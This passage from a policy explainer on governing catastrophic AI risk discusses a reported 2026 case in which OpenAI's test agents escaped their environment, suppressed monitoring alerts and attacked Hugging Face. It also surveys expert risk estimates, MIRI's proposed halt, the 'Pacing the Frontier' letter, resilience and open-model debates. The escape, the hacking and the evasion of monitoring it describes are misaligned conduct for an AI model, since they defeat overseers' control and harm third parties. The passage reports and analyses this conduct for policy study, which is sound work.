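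| **Compute governance** | Show that OpenAI had trained large models | Help officials shut down the chips after an alarm | Preserve records of computer use | Little, since OpenAI was already known as a frontier developer |
| **Incident reporting** | Require reports of earlier escapes | Require a warning to Hugging Face, if OpenAI noticed the attack | Require a report to the state | Little, unless OpenAI had detected and reported earlier escapes |
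| **Whistleblower protection** | Protect staff who reported weak security | Protect staff who raised the alarm | Protect staff who helped investigators | Unknown, because it depends on what employees had noticed |

The breach also shows that safety evaluations can create risks of their own. OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse harmful cyber requests so that it could measure their capabilities. Such tests are useful, but a law that required more of them without requiring secure test environments could make similar breaches more likely. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using its models internally, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* (2025) explains, but no outside auditor has to check whether the company follows it.

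A faster reporting deadline would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed the attack only five days after Hugging Face did. Earlier detection might have helped more, as with the Medicare breach. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

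Monitoring also has to lead to action. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected another escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. A law that required only monitoring would not have prevented that delay.

The financial penalty may be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations by each, or about $88 million if it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face traced.

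A court order could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments. If the court agrees, a judge would be setting safety rules for one company, after an accident, while its competitors followed different rules.

Ball's proposed protection would not have covered this breach, because no customer misused the models. He wrote in 2025 that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people. The first version of SB 813 was broader and might have blocked a negligence claim by Hugging Face for property damage if OpenAI's models had been certified.

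The lawsuit also shows why developers might hesitate to publish bad news. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another company's lawyers might decide it is safer not to do such research, or at least not to publish it. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, alleging that it had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. A law could reduce the incentive to stay quiet by keeping voluntary safety reports out of damages claims, while still letting victims use the underlying facts and requiring companies to report serious incidents to the state.

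## Which catastrophic risks would remain, and who thinks these are the wrong measures?

The measures described so far would give little protection against misuse of openly released models, dangerous state programmes or a gradual concentration of power, even if governments adopted all of them. Some critics think the measures are so weak that the world should halt frontier development instead. Others think governments should not focus on controlling models at all.

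### What experts expect ordinary policy to leave behind

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which respondents see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, but rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

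For each risk, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by late 2030, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

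Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, whether people misuse them or the system causes harm by itself (12%, down from 21.5%);
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%, down from 21%);
- environmental harm (12%);
- inequality and unemployment (11%);
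- centralisation of power (11%, down from 18%).

The chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people did not intend) fell from about 17% to 9%. No risk fell below 5%.

These figures average subjective estimates, and Saeri and colleagues report that respondents disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is fairly low. Some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which would add up to half the threshold over five years without any increase. A 12% chance of catastrophe therefore includes cases where the damage meets the financial threshold but fewer than a million people die. The risks also overlap, so readers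 can't add the percentages together.

The study provides even less evidence about particular measures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described pragmatic mitigations in only one sentence, so one respondent may have imagined voluntary tests and another a licensing law, and they did not ask which mitigations would work. The results suggest that experts expect pragmatic mitigations to remove up to about half of the risk in the most dangerous categories, but they do not show whether audits, lawsuits or controls on chips would account for most of that reduction. The panel also overlaps with the people behind the proposals. Robi Rahman, Cristian Trout and Elie Alhajjar, whose work on compute, insurance and legal policy appears in earlier sections, are among the paper's co-authors, many of whom were also respondents.

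### Where the measures help

The table compares the measures with five ways a catastrophe could happen. An empty cell means the measure would do little or nothing. The entries are inferences from how each measure works and do not come from the Delphi panel.

| Measure | Misuse of a hosted model | Misuse of an openly released model | Loss of control inside a company before release | State programme | Gradual loss of institutions or concentration of power |
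|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations and audits** | Find dangers in time to add safeguards | Inform the decision to release | Help if testers have access during development | | |
| **Licensing** | Requires safeguards or withdraws the model | Blocks domestic releases | Helps if training needs a licence | | Helps if its conditions limit corporate power |
| **Tort liability** | Rewards care, up to the company's assets | Makes rich developers more cautious | Punishes small escapes | | |
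| **Compute governance** | Identifies developers to test | Delays some foreign training | Lets officials shut down chips | Finds or slows large projects | |
| **Incident reporting and whistleblower protection** | Warns after failed attempts | Protects staff who object to a release | Warns after small escapes | | |

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can add filters, close suspicious accounts or switch the model off. Evaluations can show when such steps are needed, and a release licence can make them compulsory. Liability gives the developer a financial reason to be careful, but only up to the value of its assets. Compute governance helps only indirectly, by showing officials which developers to test. Reports of failed attacks can warn other developers.

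**An openly released model** is much harder to control because nobody can recall the copies. Evaluations help only if they are done before release and test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. A licensing authority can block only domestic releases, and lawsuits deter mainly rich developers within a court's reach. Export controls can delay foreign developers that need American chips. Developers can't see how people use downloaded copies, so they will have few incidents to report. Legal protection might still help an employee reveal that managers ignored an alarming test before release.

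**Loss of control before release** happens too early for a release licence to help, but a training licence could require secure test environments. Evaluators with access during development could look for deception or attempts to escape. Courts can punish a company for a small escape, but the company could not pay for the damage if humans lost control everywhere. Officials could shut down the chips running the model if someone warned them before it copied itself elsewhere, and reports of earlier escapes might provide that warning.

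**A state programme** has four empty cells because those four measures rely on a government to enforce them. A government that builds dangerous AI in secret is unlikely to refuse itself a licence, submit to an independent audit or pay damages, and it may prosecute a whistleblower. Other governments can still restrict its access to chips or look for its data centres, but these measures will work less well if the government makes its own chips or divides them among small sites.

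Concentrating AI in government hands could reduce one danger while increasing others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers an American national project that would race for control of advanced AI. It rates the project's risk of misuse as low, because fewer people would have access to the models, but its risks of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, the institute whose researchers drafted the strictest compute treaty.

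**Gradual loss of institutions or concentration of power** offers no single moment for the measures to act. Tests examine individual models rather than the economy as a whole. It is hard to sue over a general loss of political influence, and no single event triggers an incident report. Counting chips does not change who owns them, and giving a government control over them may concentrate power further. Licensing has an entry because its conditions could go beyond safety, as in Representative Jayapal's proposal to stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

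Saeri and colleagues discuss an argument about how such a loss might happen. Governments and companies now depend on people's labour and consent, so strikes and votes can constrain them. If AI replaces much of that labour, these checks may weaken without anyone breaking into a computer or releasing a virus. Competition law and labour protections address this more directly than model tests. The five measures also do little about inequality and unemployment or environmental harm, so they largely miss three of the five risks the panel left above 10%.

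### The case for a halt

MIRI's researchers think the measures are too weak for the danger they fear most, a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing goals into its code, and that nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. If a model turns out to have the wrong goals when it is already more capable than people, developers may not get a second attempt.

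On this view, a licensing authority could not solve the problem because it would not know what to require. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its safety plan without knowing whether the plan would work. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the United States and China lead a global halt, which might last for decades. The halt could end once researchers had a record of solving the technical problem over several years and governments had strong controls on misuse.

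The draft agreement would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research into more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but think this one is necessary to keep the cap effective. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run at the cap could in five years match one that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved it sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

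They oppose waiting for clearer evidence because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more intrusive. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

The best reply is that a halt would itself be seriously dangerous. It would give up many benefits of more capable general-purpose AI, although the draft agreement allows specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis. The draft would also permit military attacks, as a last resort, on facilities developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Such an attack on a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Compliance would also be difficult to check, especially at small sites.

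Whether those dangers are worth accepting depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, but experts' estimates vary widely. Someone who trusts the Delphi panel could argue that ordinary policy might nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, with much smaller downsides. Scher and colleagues could answer that the remaining 9% chance is still far higher than the risk society accepts from nuclear power. The comparison is loose because the panel's definition of catastrophe includes events far less severe than extinction.

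Supporters of a halt can also support weaker measures. MIRI's suggested path to a halt begins with tracking chips, sharing some information and setting up emergency communication between the United States and China. MIRI also called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, "an exciting step". Its researchers see such measures as a useful start, whereas many other supporters of these measures would be content with them alone.

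### A request for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan's Fortune report, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), explains that these tools would be used to slow development if that became necessary.

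The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He quotes a count, based on LinkedIn figures for the size of each company, which suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. Those are large numbers for a statement of this kind, but they do not show what the other employees thought.

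The request follows from competition between the companies. Each might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race. But a company that slows down alone loses ground whether or not its competitors are careful, so all of them may keep racing. Sam Altman said after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

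The statement and MIRI's draft agreement make different demands:

| | "Pacing the Frontier" | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **What governments would do** | Develop ways to slow AI development | Ban large training runs and some research |
| **When development would slow** | Only if governments later decide that it should | When the agreement takes effect |
| **Limit on training** | None specified | 10²⁴ FLOP |
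| **How long it would last** | Not specified | Until the main dangers are under control, possibly decades |

The demands still overlap. Barnett and Scher had already proposed an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and thought that even people who saw no need for a halt should want the switch to exist. The letter's signatories asked for something similar without agreeing on when to use it. One signatory at OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban, while another said he was not in favour of stopping. This is an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it, and it will be harder to maintain when someone has to decide whether to slow down.

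Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the statement but thought it far too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, so people could sign without acknowledging the greater danger. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks a blunter text would have lost many signatures. The signatories can also answer that the tools take years to build. If, as one estimate suggests, chip companies need up to four years to develop secure monitoring hardware, governments should start before they agree on when to use it. Governments that have the tools may still be unwilling to use them.

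### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that controlling models is mostly the wrong goal. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. Narayanan expects its transformative effects to take decades, according to the slides for his talk on the essay. If so, there would be time to adapt, and drastic restrictions based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence could do more harm than good.

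They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their four kinds of resilience policy:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy capacity that effective defences need;
- taking steps that would help however AI develops;
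- taking steps that make sense if AI remains under human control.

A follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The policy fails if one capable model leaks, whereas defences spread throughout society do not all fail at once. For example, a hospital with secure software and working backups is safer whether its attacker uses an American model, a foreign one or no AI at all. Resilience could therefore help most with openly released models and foreign state programmes, where the table's entries are weakest.

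The best reply is that some attacks may take far fewer resources than the defences against them, with biological weapons a possible example, according to Scher and colleagues. In computer security, defenders might eventually win, but models may learn to attack systems before anyone has repaired them all. The Hugging Face breach makes this concern more concrete. The AI Futures Project also disputes the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, there may be too little time to adapt.

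Slowing AI could also slow the work on defences. Pachocki signed "Pacing the Frontier" but wrote that powerful AI would be necessary to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He added, in a September 2026 passage quoted by Willison, that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Resilience can be combined with the measures in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor joined the *AI 2027* forecasters in supporting audits, transparency and whistleblower protection, which also give defenders useful information. They object mainly to policies that restrict who may have powerful models. They acknowledge that governments have invested little in resilience, partly because it is easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than to improve policy across society. Resilience depends on thousands of hospitals, utilities and public agencies, so it can also fail in places if nobody pays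 for the work.

### Open models and concentrated power

Advocates of open models fear that safety rules will leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies. On 24 July 2026, four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, a group of companies organised by Microsoft published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. They argued that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that each becomes a single point of failure if everyone depends on a few of them. They added that open weights let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards.

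This objection also applies to liability, audits and chip controls. Liability may make open release too risky for a developer that cannot control what users do. Audits are easier for rich companies to afford, and chip controls could give a government power over who develops AI. The Delphi panel's ratings show that people outside the open-model companies also worry about concentrated power. Those companies have commercial interests as well. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models.

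The best reply is that openness spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. If researchers find a fault in an open model, they cannot make a criminal install the repaired version. Anthropic, which did not sign, warned in its own response about biological attacks, cyberattacks and authoritarian governments, but denied that it had ever advocated a ban on open models. A narrower policy could test the most capable models before release and leave the rest alone. That would protect much of the open-model community, but the companies allowed to keep the most capable models closed would still gain power.

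Scher and colleagues instead reply that if a private company built superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, which they think would be more dangerous than the monitoring a halt requires. Their argument depends on superintelligence being close. Someone who doubts that would think a halt is certain to increase state power, while the superintelligence it protects against may never exist.

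### Attention to present harms

Some AI ethics researchers object that concern about catastrophe diverts effort from people AI is already harming, as the pause letter's critics argued in 2023. A more technical objection supports similar priorities. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and produce code. These uses can cause very different harms and often share only technical features, such as the model's size or training compute. A rule based on those features barely addresses whether an employer treats applicants fairly.

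Wang and colleagues would instead regulate particular uses and their effects, and would look outside the AI system for ways to prevent harm. This approach can also support resilience. For example, officials might guard against a biological threat by checking orders for dangerous DNA as well as testing the chatbot. The case for resilience is compatible with rules on current AI. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

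The best reply is that some catastrophic dangers arise outside any use a regulator could supervise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and a terrorist will ignore a rule about permitted uses. For these cases, someone has to examine the model and the company that built it.

It is hard to tell whether work on catastrophic risks displaces work on present harms. Europe's delay to its rules on high-risk uses fits the ethics researchers' complaint, as does the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, which threatened California's law on disclosing training data. But legislators had other reasons for both, such as missing technical standards in Europe and the wish for a single national rule in the United States.
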